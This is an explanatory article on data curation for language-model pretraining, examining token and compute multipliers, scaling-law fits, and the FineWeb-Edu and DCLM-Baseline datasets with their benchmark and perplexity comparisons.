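# How many unfiltered tokens is one curated token worth?

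## What it means for one curated token to be worth several unfiltered ones

A large language model learns by predicting text. Its developers split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it gives a high probability to the next token. Most of the text comes from web crawls, in which programs follow links from page to page and save what they find. The best-known public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes snapshots of the web.

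Raw crawl text is poor on average, with menus, spam, duplicate pages and lists of product codes mixed in with encyclopedia articles. Developers therefore extract the readable text from each page, delete duplicates and remove pages that fail crude rules about length or symbols. They often then score the remaining pages with a small model, called a classifier, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the pages. Curation refers to all of these steps.

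Curated text usually trains a better model than the same amount of unfiltered text, and researchers often express the gain as an exchange rate, such as one curated token being worth three, five or ten unfiltered ones. Whether such a rate is meaningful depends on how the gain is measured, which unfiltered text is used for comparison, and whether the rate stays the same in longer training runs.

Researchers measure what a model gains from its training tokens by its loss or its benchmark accuracy. Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions on a text, and it is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. Developers compute it on held-out text, which they kept out of training. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a standard test, such as ARC (school science questions) or PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Loss changes smoothly during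 training. Accuracy is closer to what people want from a model, but it is noisier and can stay at the level of random guessing for a long time before it changes.

### Across the gap or down it

If we plot performance against the number of training tokens, models trained on curated text form a higher curve than models trained on the baseline pool, the less filtered text that the curated dataset is compared with. We can measure the gap between the curves in two ways.

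The vertical gap is the difference in score at equal tokens. Measuring it takes two training runs, and most papers report it. The horizontal distance is the difference in tokens at equal score, and the token multiplier expresses that distance as a ratio. It is the number of baseline tokens needed to match a model's performance, divided by the number of curated tokens that model was trained on. If a model reaches 60% on a test after 100 billion curated tokens, and a baseline model needs 300 billion tokens to get there, the token multiplier is 3. The compute multiplier is the same ratio for training computation, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform).

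A large vertical gap need not mean a large multiplier. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, supplies both measures for the same datasets. Its method selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the selected pages raised accuracy on PIQA from 78.2% to 81.3%, and on TriviaQA, a quiz of general knowledge, from 33.7% to 40.4%. The gain on TriviaQA is more than twice as big. Yet the compute multiplier was 9.7 on PIQA and only 3.0 on TriviaQA. The likely reason is slope. Where the baseline curve has almost flattened out, three points of accuracy are a very long way off, and where it is still climbing steeply, more training buys seven points fairly soon. (The scores come from a single model size, while the multipliers are averages over many sizes, so the comparison is a loose one.)

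Measuring the horizontal distance takes more work. Researchers have to either train the baseline model long enough to catch up or fit a curve to shorter runs and read the answer off it. The Apple researchers fitted curves of accuracy against compute for each dataset, split the accuracy range into bins, divided baseline FLOPs by curated FLOPs within each bin, and averaged the ratios. This average is a fair summary if the two curves run parallel, but it doesn't show whether they converge or diverge.

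The baseline pool deserves the same scrutiny, because "unfiltered" rarely means raw. In the Apple paper, the "no filter" rows for one of the two pools refer to 24 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already gone through the RefinedWeb cleaning pipeline. The same curated dataset would presumably have a higher multiplier against a dirtier pool.

A filter also discards text. The retained fraction is the share of the baseline pool's tokens that the filter keeps. Apple's default setting keeps the top 10% of tokens, a retained fraction of 0.1. The break-even multiplier is the token multiplier at which the filtered stock is worth as much as the pool it came from. It equals one divided by the retained fraction, which is 10 in this case. Developers with more text than they can train on can ignore this number, but it is decisive for estimating how long the world's text will last. Developers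 who have run out of curated text can also train on it again. One complete pass over a dataset is an epoch, and a repeated token generally teaches a model less than a fresh one, so a multiplier measured in a single epoch does not apply to the fifth.

### Why both models must face the same text

Comparing training losses does not show which dataset is more useful, because some text is easier to predict. A dataset of nursery rhymes, for example, would give a very low loss.

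The Apple paper estimates the loss a model would approach with unlimited size and unlimited data. On validation text from the pretraining dataset itself, this floor was about 1.69 for an unfiltered pool and about 1.29 when the researchers kept only the 3% of tokens most similar to their benchmarks. This gap doesn't show that unfiltered training could never catch up, because the two figures describe different text. When the researchers tested the same two sets of models on identical text, the correct answers to the ARC-Easy questions, the large advantage disappeared. The estimated floor was slightly worse for the filtered models, at 0.45 against 0.38 bits per byte (a form of loss that counts bytes of text instead of tokens), but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the reversal may be noise.

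A multiplier must compare both models on the same test, and its value depends on which test is used. A filter that favours encyclopedic prose will look better on held-out text from Wikipedia and may look worse on held-out text from discussion forums. No held-out text is neutral, so a multiplier is incomplete without the name of its test.

### Three ways to bend a curve

Whether the exchange rate stays the same as training grows is a question about the shape of the two curves, and here a formula helps. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or accuracy from model size and number of training tokens. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models in 2022 and built one called Chinchilla on the results:

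L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model and no amount of data can remove. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to their training runs. The exponent β sets how quickly the data term shrinks as D grows, and B sets its scale.

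Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) give the best constants for worked examples in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours of dots in a published figure, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, the refitted formula gives a floor of 1.817, a size penalty of 0.182 and a data penalty of 0.175, for a total loss of 2.173.

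We can compare two models of the same size, one trained on D₁ curated tokens and the other on D₀ baseline tokens, by finding when their losses on the same test text are equal. The size penalty appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. The remaining relation between D₁ and D₀ depends on which constant the curation has changed.

**Curation changes only B.** Write B′ for the curated value. Equal loss requires

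B/D₀^β = B′/D₁^β, and therefore D₀/D₁ = (B/B′)^(1/β).

Neither D nor N appears on the right-hand side, so the token multiplier is the same for short and long runs and for small and large models. This is what people have in mind when they say a curated token is "worth" several others, and it is the only one of the three cases in which the phrase is strictly true. Some researchers assume a constant multiplier from the start. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) replaces D with a number of "effective" tokens, which is D times a quality factor. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) divides the data penalty by a power of a quality score. Both papers use quality to rescale the token count and leave the exponent unchanged.

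With β = 0.3658, the power 1/β is about 2.73, so modest improvements are equivalent to large increases in tokens. Halving B is worth about 6.7 times the tokens, and cutting it by 10% is worth about 1.33 times. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, halving B lowers the total loss by 4%, from 2.17 to 2.09, and the 10% cut lowers it by less than 1%. The 10% cut sounds more impressive when reported as a third more data than as a reduction in loss.

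The power also magnifies errors in β. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 on β. Within one standard error, halving B makes a curated token worth between 6.0 and 7.4 unfiltered ones. With Hoffmann's original exponent, 0.2849, it would be worth 11.4.

**Curation changes β.** Write β′ for the curated exponent and let B change too if it likes. Then

D₀/D₁ = (B/B′)^(1/β) × D₁^((β′ − β)/β).

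The second factor contains D₁, so the multiplier depends on the length of the run. The advantage of curated data grows with training if the curated exponent is higher and shrinks if it is lower. If it shrinks, the two curves eventually meet at the crossover point, the amount of training beyond which the less filtered dataset gives the better model.

A small drop in the exponent can erase a filter's advantage. Suppose a filter halves B, which on its own would be worth 6.7 times the tokens, but lowers the exponent from 0.3658 to 0.34. The curves then cross at about 465 billion tokens, a short run by current standards. The difference in exponents is 0.026, barely more than the standard error in the previous paragraphs, so a researcher could fit both curves with ordinary care and not know whether the filter's advantage was permanent or about to vanish. Differences in exponent do occur in practice.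 In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtered models improved more slowly with compute on the subject the researchers wanted them not to learn.

**Curation changes E.** The floor can move as well. Good curation might lower it on a given test, if the discarded text taught the model habits that more data would never undo. Or curation might raise it, if the filter removed the only pages that covered some of the material in the test. Suppose it lowers the floor by an amount δ. Equal loss now requires

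B/D₀^β = B/D₁^β − δ.

As D₁ grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and then becomes negative. Once it reaches zero, no D₀ satisfies the equation, so no amount of baseline text can train a model that matches the curated one. The token multiplier is then infinite or, more sensibly, no longer a useful quantity. With δ = 0.02 and the constants above, this happens at about 52 trillion curated tokens.

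If the filter raises the floor while lowering B, the curated data is instead better for short training runs and worse for long ones. If B is halved and the floor rises by 0.02, the crossover comes at about 8 trillion tokens. The table gives the token multiplier for these examples at three training lengths, calculated with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. The changes to B and the floor are invented for illustration.

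| What curation does | 140 billion curated tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Raises β to 0.38 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Halves B, lowers β to 0.34 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Lowers E by 0.02 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 14 |
| Halves B, raises E by 0.02 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.74 |

Someone who measured only at 140 billion tokens would get a positive result in every row. They would report a multiplier of 3.8 for the bottom row and 1.4 for the row above it, and would recommend the wrong dataset for a run of 14 trillion tokens.

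Curation may also change A or α, which would make its benefit depend on model size. At a fixed model size, the size penalty is a constant, so a change in it has the same effect as a change in E, and the multiplier will vary with D in the same way.

The crossover has to be located empirically, and it can be very far away. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that raw Common Crawl overtakes the filtered datasets tested only at very large amounts of compute, up to about 10^30 FLOPs. A crossover that distant has no practical bearing on training runs planned today, but it matters for estimating the long-run value of text.

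In principle, one could work out how many unfiltered tokens a curated token is worth by fitting the formula to each dataset and comparing the constants, but the constants are hard to estimate precisely. The estimate of B in the table's source is 2085 with a standard error of 1293, because raising B and β together produces nearly the same curve over the range where there are data. Comparing B between two datasets therefore means little unless β and E are the same in both fits.

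In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the standard formula to each in the usual way, and then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. They compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits at scales up to 300 times the largest run. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the mildest case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, but a better search would not remove all of it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

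Different fits to the same curve can disagree by as much as a factor of 14, so a multiplier of 3 between two extrapolated curves is too small to count as a finding. Multipliers that researchers read within the range of their training runs are much more reliable, because there the fits have to match the data and so roughly match each other.

### From compute back to tokens

Many of the published numbers are compute multipliers, a term that entered general use from industry. James Betker (2023), in *Compute Multipliers*, took it from two interviews with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and defined it as any discovery that reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed test loss "across all model scales". The two rows of the table that fall below 1 in longer runs would not meet this definition. For a new dataset, however, Betker recommends the vertical comparison, which involves training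 two otherwise identical models for the same number of tokens and seeing which has the lower loss.

Amodei brought the term "compute multiplier" to a wider audience in January 2025 with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He describes a 2x multiplier as an innovation that gets the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that AI companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while a very large one of about 10x. Most of his examples concern model design and hardware efficiency, but better data also counts as a compute multiplier because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given score.

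Training compute is usually approximated as C = 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Converting compute to tokens therefore depends on how the model's size changes, if at all, as the baseline is given more compute to match the model trained on curated data.

If the model stays the same size, N cancels, and C₀/C₁ = D₀/D₁. The compute multiplier and the token multiplier are equal.

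If the model grows along with the data, they are not. Developers who want the most from a fixed budget train at the compute-optimal point, the model size and token count that give the best performance for a fixed amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this means scaling the two together, and Chinchilla used about 20 tokens per parameter. Write r for that ratio. Then N = D/r, the cost is C = 6D²/r, and

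C₀/C₁ = (D₀/D₁)².

In a compute-optimal comparison, the token multiplier is the square root of the compute multiplier. Apple's headline compute multiplier of 4.7 over no filtering corresponds to only about 2.2 times the tokens, because the unfiltered baseline catches up by using a bigger model as well as more text.

These two conventions give results different enough to cause confusion. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 140 billion tokens, a curation step that halves B is worth 6.7 times the tokens and 6.7 times the compute if the model size is fixed. If the baseline model instead grows at a constant 20 tokens per parameter, the same step is worth 2.2 times the tokens and 4.8 times the compute. An author could report any of these three numbers for the same improvement to the same dataset.

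The square root holds only if the best ratio r is the same for both datasets, and there is a good argument that it should not be. If each curated token is worth m baseline tokens, reaching a given loss takes the least compute when the model stays the same size and trains on 1/m as much text. The best ratio for curated data is then lower by a factor of m, and the token and compute multipliers both equal m again. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues that better data favours fewer tokens per parameter. The Apple paper instead reports about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter whichever filter the researchers applied, with no visible trend as compute grew. The square root is therefore the right conversion for Apple's figures, and the difference between 10 and 12 would change the result by only about 10%. But the flat ratio also suggests that Apple's filters do not simply change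 B, which is the only case in which the multiplier would have been constant.

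## FineWeb-Edu and the claim of ten times fewer tokens

In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, reported that models trained on its dataset FineWeb-Edu needed about a tenth as many tokens to reach the same MMLU score as models trained on other web datasets. MMLU is a set of four-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. This result is a true token multiplier, and the company published enough of its method for outsiders to see what it is based on.

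### From 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They extracted the text, then dropped adult sites, pages not in English and pages full of repetition, which left 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicate pages within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and further rules about punctuation, short lines and repeated lines left 15 trillion. Each step raised benchmark scores. The baseline pool for FineWeb-Edu had therefore already lost more than half of its tokens to cleaning before they selected pages for educational content.

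The 15 trillion tokens are not all distinct, because the same page can appear in many snapshots. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots. In one snapshot from 2013, this kept only a tenth of the text, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. Pages that never recur include a lot of advertising and keyword lists. So they left the cross-snapshot duplicates in. When they kept only one page per web address, the 20 trillion tokens shrank to 5.6 trillion.

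To find the educational pages, they first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, grade 460,000 pages from a single 2024 snapshot on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompt awards points cumulatively. A page earns the first point for containing some basic information on educational topics, the third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. The researchers aimed the prompt at school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers.

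Grading all of FineWeb with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model would have cost far too much, so the FineWeb team trained a small classifier to imitate its grades. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression fitted to 410,000 of Llama's grades predicts the page's grade from those numbers. On 50,000 held-out test pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at separating pages that Llama graded 3 or higher from the rest. F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that Llama also graded 3 or higher with the share of all such pages that the classifier found. The test used no human grades, so the score measures only agreement with Llama.

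Running the classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. Pages with a predicted grade of at least 3 went into FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. The retained fraction is about 0.087, and the break-even multiplier is about 11.5. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a web report that accompanies the paper, also describes a looser version with a minimum grade of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens. Its retained fraction is 0.36, and its break-even multiplier is 2.8.

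### Choosing the threshold

Penedo and colleagues chose the minimum grade of 3 by experiment. They trained identical models on 28 billion tokens of FineWeb and of versions filtered at minimum grades of 2, 3 and 4. The models had 1.71 billion parameters according to the paper and 1.82 billion according to the web report. A minimum of 3 gave the best average over the benchmarks. The researchers plotted these scores but did not tabulate them. The web report also describes results by benchmark from a shorter test, with 8 billion tokens from one snapshot. In that test, raising the minimum above 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on PIQA and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The best threshold depends on how much weight each benchmark gets, and a developer who cared only about MMLU would have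 chosen a higher minimum.

The main comparison used the same kind of model, trained on 350 billion tokens from each of a dozen or so public datasets. Replacing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%. Scores on OpenBookQA, another science quiz, also improved markedly, while HellaSwag scores fell slightly. The average over all eight benchmarks rose by about 2 points, and if the eight count equally, MMLU and ARC account for 1.9 of them. The changes in the other six (HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA, CommonSenseQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande) should therefore roughly cancel out, though the published scores are too rounded to be sure.

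The paper's general procedure was to train two models on each version of a dataset, with different random samples and starting parameters, and average their scores. For the 350-billion-token comparison, however, Hugging Face's public collection of the trained models, *Dataset comparison models*, lists one model for each dataset, including FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb and C4. The models are all the same size.

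### Where the ten comes from

The paper and the web report word the claim differently. Penedo and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu matches the final MMLU performance of Matrix, another curated corpus, "with almost 10x fewer tokens". They used only the English part of Matrix that comes from Common Crawl. According to the caption of the accompanying plot, the FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% accuracy on MMLU after 38 billion training tokens, and the Matrix model reached a similar accuracy at 300 billion.

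Dividing 300 by 38 gives 7.9. To get "almost 10" we have to use the full 350 billion tokens of the Matrix run, which gives 9.2. Both readings are defensible, because the text refers to Matrix's final performance and the caption to the point where Matrix reached that performance. The Matrix curve was presumably nearly flat by then, so counting the last 50 billion tokens raises the multiplier from 7.9 to 9.2 even though they barely changed the score.

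In the web report, Hugging Face instead describes FineWeb-Edu as "requiring 10x fewer tokens compared to C4 and Dolma to match MMLU results". C4 is a cleaned crawl that Google researchers released in 2019, and Dolma is an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Hugging Face doesn't state which MMLU score was matched, but the claim is at least consistent with the paper, where Matrix came second on MMLU, ahead of C4 and Dolma. Repeated data complicates the C4 comparison, because C4 contains only about 172 billion tokens and a 350-billion-token run goes through it about twice.

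Neither document states the multiplier against FineWeb itself, which the break-even calculation needs, but the published scores give a lower bound. The FineWeb model finished its 350 billion tokens at about 33%, and the FineWeb-Edu model had passed that level by 38 billion. The multiplier is therefore above 9.2 at this score. The scores don't show whether it also exceeds the break-even value of 11.5, because the FineWeb run ended before its model reached the score the FineWeb-Edu model had at 38 billion tokens.

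All of these figures come from one level of accuracy. The researchers plotted whole curves, but they quote only the point where the baseline happened to finish. A multiplier that held at 28%, 30% and 33% accuracy would be much better evidence that an educational token is worth a fixed number of ordinary ones. The range for such a check is narrow, since random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and the best model in the comparison reached 37%.

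Small errors in the score also change the multiplier substantially. Between 38 billion and 350 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model's MMLU score rose from 33.6% to 37%, or about 3.5 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, one point of accuracy corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in tokens. Penedo and colleagues capped their larger benchmarks at 1,000 questions. If the cap applied to MMLU as a whole, the sampling error on a score near 33.6% would be about 1.5 points, which alone could change a multiplier of 9 to 3 or 24. If it applied to each of the 57 subjects separately, the error would be about 0.4 points and the multiplier would be fairly reliable.

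The reported number is probably too low because of how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, changed during training. The researchers lowered it gradually, and models tend to gain accuracy as it falls. At 38 billion tokens the FineWeb-Edu model was still training at nearly the full rate, while the Matrix model at 300 billion was close to the end of its schedule. A FineWeb-Edu run planned for 38 billion tokens from the start would likely have scored above 33.6%.

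People retelling the claim could easily drop its restriction to MMLU. The Decoder's *Research shows that high quality education data is key to AI performance* said that datasets like C4 or Dolma need up to ten times more training data to reach FineWeb-Edu's performance, but that sentence didn't mention a benchmark.

### A school filter and school tests

The largest gains came on benchmarks that resemble the text the classifier selects. Llama graded pages by how useful they were for teaching the school curriculum, ARC consists of school science questions, and much of MMLU comes from exams. When Penedo and colleagues sorted samples of both datasets by topic, FineWeb-Edu had more text on education, history and culture, and less on business, entertainment, travel and property. Nobody showed the classifier any test questions, but the tenfold figure still comes from a test on which this filter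 should do unusually well.

Results on other kinds of text are very different. The researchers measured both models' perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on Paloma, a collection of text from many sources. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table shows some of the results.

| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
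|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia, general sample | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Common Crawl pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African-American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb lowers perplexity on science and mathematics but raises it on most of the informal web. The result also depends on the subject within Wikipedia, where perplexity on articles about the arts and entertainment rose from 13.7 to 19.0. Some of FineWeb's advantage comes from its resemblance to the test text, but some of FineWeb-Edu's advantage on exam questions comes from the same kind of resemblance.

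We can convert the Common Crawl row very roughly into the same units as the tenfold claim. The difference in loss is about 0.23. If both models trained on 350 billion tokens, and if the scaling-law constants of Besiroglu and colleagues hold for this text, which they may well not, a FineWeb model would have matched the FineWeb-Edu model's loss after about 19 billion tokens. That would be a token multiplier of about 0.06, making one educational token worth about an eighteenth of an ordinary one on this test, compared with more than nine ordinary tokens on MMLU. Apple's researchers later found less extreme variation between benchmarks when they fitted scaling curves to their own filters.

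### FineWeb-Edu in later tests

Other groups have reproduced the basic pattern. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, began its set of reference models, *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, by tuning the training of 1.3-billion-parameter models until they matched the scores of Hugging Face's models, each trained on 350 billion tokens of either C4 or FineWeb-Edu. This is a modest confirmation because the tuning aimed for a match, but it suggests that the original scores were not specific to one company's software.

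*Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) provides a closer comparison, between mixes of FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and its own newly filtered version of FineWeb. On ARC-Easy, the easier half of ARC, the FineWeb mix scored 55.6%, the FineWeb-Edu mix 67.1% and the new dataset 68.0%. On the harder half, ARC-Challenge, the scores were 24.2%, 32.3% and 33.4%. HellaSwag scores were nearly the same for all three, at 40.3%, 40.2% and 39.7%. A year of further work on the filter thus added about one point on ARC to the eight to twelve that FineWeb-Edu had gained over FineWeb.

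FineWeb-Edu still does well on school science in very small models. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models with 402 million parameters on 8.5 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 56.0% on ARC-Easy, against 51.0% for a model trained on DCLM, a rival filtered dataset from 2024. But the FineWeb-Edu model scored only 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing, so models this small can't be used to check the tenfold claim on MMLU.

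Among larger models, those trained on newer datasets score higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, at least on MMLU. When researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 42.9%, the DCLM model 53.4% and the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, a later dataset, 59.0%. By 2025, FineWeb-Edu had become a baseline for other people's filters to beat on MMLU, the benchmark that had made it well known. Hugging Face has since extended FineWeb to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, and its *FinePDFs-Edu* dataset applies FineWeb-Edu's method, with a newer grading model, to PDF documents in 69 languages.

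The 8-billion-parameter comparison also included the looser version of FineWeb-Edu, which has a minimum grade of 2. The model trained on it scored 42.4%, half a point below the one trained on the standard version. Over a training run of that length, discarding another four trillion tokens barely helped, even on MMLU.

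## DCLM-Baseline at two training lengths

DCLM, the dataset that beat FineWeb-Edu by ten points on MMLU in the 8-billion-parameter comparison, came out of an attempt to make such comparisons fair. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers usually test their datasets on models with different designs, settings and amounts of compute, so nobody can tell how much of a gain comes from the text. They set up a contest in which only the training text varies. Participants choose a training set from a fixed pool of web pages by any method, train a model on it with a prescribed recipe, and test the model on 53 tasks.

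The pool has 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion pages, which is everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. Li and colleagues re-extracted the text from the pages but did not filter it. The contest has five sizes. In the smallest, a model with 412 million parameters trains on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes about 26 hours on one H100 chip. In the largest, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trains on 276 billion tokens, which takes 7,300 H100 hours. Each size comes with its own random slice of the pool, about 57 times as large as the training run. Participants can throw away 98% of their slice without repeating a page, so the contest rewards strict filters and does not penalize discarding text.

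The model, the training recipe and the number of tokens are all fixed, so the results are differences in score between datasets. One training run per dataset is enough to rank them, but not to calculate how many unfiltered tokens one curated token is worth.

In one set of runs, Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu and on their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, for both 140 billion and 280 billion tokens. The DCLM model scored 38.3% on MMLU after 140 billion tokens, and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3% after 280 billion. The 140-billion-token DCLM model also had a higher average on 22 tests (44.1 against 41.9) and on all 53 (25.0 against 24.5), with both averages rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. One DCLM token was therefore worth at least two FineWeb-Edu tokens, although a rerun could easily reverse the narrower margins.

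The efficiency figure in the paper's abstract compares two whole projects, so it can't be used as a multiplier for the filter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 63.7% on MMLU with 6.6 times less compute than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which scored 66.2%. Besides the difference in scores, the models have different designs, and Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to the training text.

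### Choosing the classifier

To make DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues applied the rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier cleaned crawl, and removed duplicates. They then scored every remaining page with fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of adjacent words, and kept the top 10%. The finished dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the raw pool.

The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages. The other half, the positive examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that most of these positive examples are question-and-answer text, unlike an encyclopedia or a book. The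 classifier therefore gives high scores to pages that read like somebody answering a question.

The choice of positive examples strongly affected the classifier's results. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, averaged 41.0 on the 22 tests when the positive examples came from OpenHermes and ELI5. The average was 37.5 with a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone and 34.7 with the Reddit-linked pages alone. In a separate comparison at the same scale, RefinedWeb scored 36.9 with no classifier, so the last two classifiers may have lowered the score. Keeping more text with the OpenHermes and ELI5 classifier also lowered the score, to 39.8 for the top 15% of pages and 38.7 for the top 20%.

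Li and colleagues chose the winning filter by its benchmark scores, so they fitted it to the tests, though only through a handful of decisions. They ruled out the cruder explanation that the filter had gathered pages containing the test questions. When they deleted the MMLU and HellaSwag questions they could find in DCLM-Baseline and retrained, the scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag.

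### How well small runs predict large ones

Most participants can't afford to train the larger models, so the contest is useful only if a dataset that wins with a small model also wins with a big one. Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods at several model sizes. The scores of models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.838 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The correlation rose to 0.956 for models with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.982 for those with 2.8 billion.

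These high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that the methods rank in the same order at small and large scale. The paper calls them rank correlations but reports Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. With ten methods, a few that produce clearly bad datasets can make r high even if the best two swap places. At 412 million parameters, the small-scale score accounts for only 70% of the variance in the large-scale score (0.838 squared), which is enough to rule out poor methods but not to choose between two good ones.

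All the models in this comparison also trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the correlations show that rankings carry over to bigger models trained at the same ratio. They don't show what happens when a model of a given size trains for much longer, which is how developers now train most models they intend to release.

### Turning points into tokens

In the longer test, for *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Apple's researchers used their own recipe to train 7-billion-parameter models with and without the DCLM classifier, on 140 billion tokens and again on 1.4 trillion. Their baseline pool had already been cleaned with RefinedWeb's rules and was about a tenth the size of the raw pool, whereas *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares DCLM's filters with raw Common Crawl. The classifier kept the top 10% of tokens, so the break-even multiplier is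 again 10.

On an average of ten benchmarks, the unfiltered model scored 56.0 after 140 billion tokens and 63.3 after 1.4 trillion. The filtered model scored 61.0 and 64.8 at the same two lengths. We can estimate a token multiplier by assuming that the unfiltered score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The filtered model's 5.0-point lead at 140 billion tokens is 0.68 of the 7.3 points the unfiltered model gained from ten times as many tokens, so the multiplier is 10 to the power 0.68, or about 4.8. An unfiltered model would therefore need about 680 billion tokens to match one trained on 140 billion filtered tokens.

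The table gives the same calculation for each benchmark. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it picks the noun that a pronoun refers to. SciQ has science questions, and WebQuestions has short factual ones. Where the model trained on 140 billion filtered tokens already beat the one trained on 1.4 trillion unfiltered tokens, the multiplier is above 10, but two training lengths aren't enough to estimate it more precisely.

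| Benchmark | No filter, 140B | DCLM, 140B | No filter, 1.4T | DCLM, 1.4T | Token multiplier at 140B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | above 10 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.0 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 50.7 | above 10 |
| SciQ | 94.0 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.9 | above 10 |
| MMLU | 27.4 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 63.1 | 8.6 |
| WinoGrande | 68.4 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | 71.2 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 3.0 |
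| HellaSwag | 56.1 | 57.0 | 60.5 | 60.4 | 1.6 |
| TriviaQA | 33.7 | 35.7 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 1.6 |
| WebQuestions | 19.8 | 20.1 | 25.6 | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 56.0 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 4.8 |

The filter helps a lot with school science and exams but barely helps with everyday plausibility and factual recall. FineWeb-Edu showed a similar pattern, even though this filter's positive examples have little to do with school. The average multiplier of 4.8 is less than half the break-even value.

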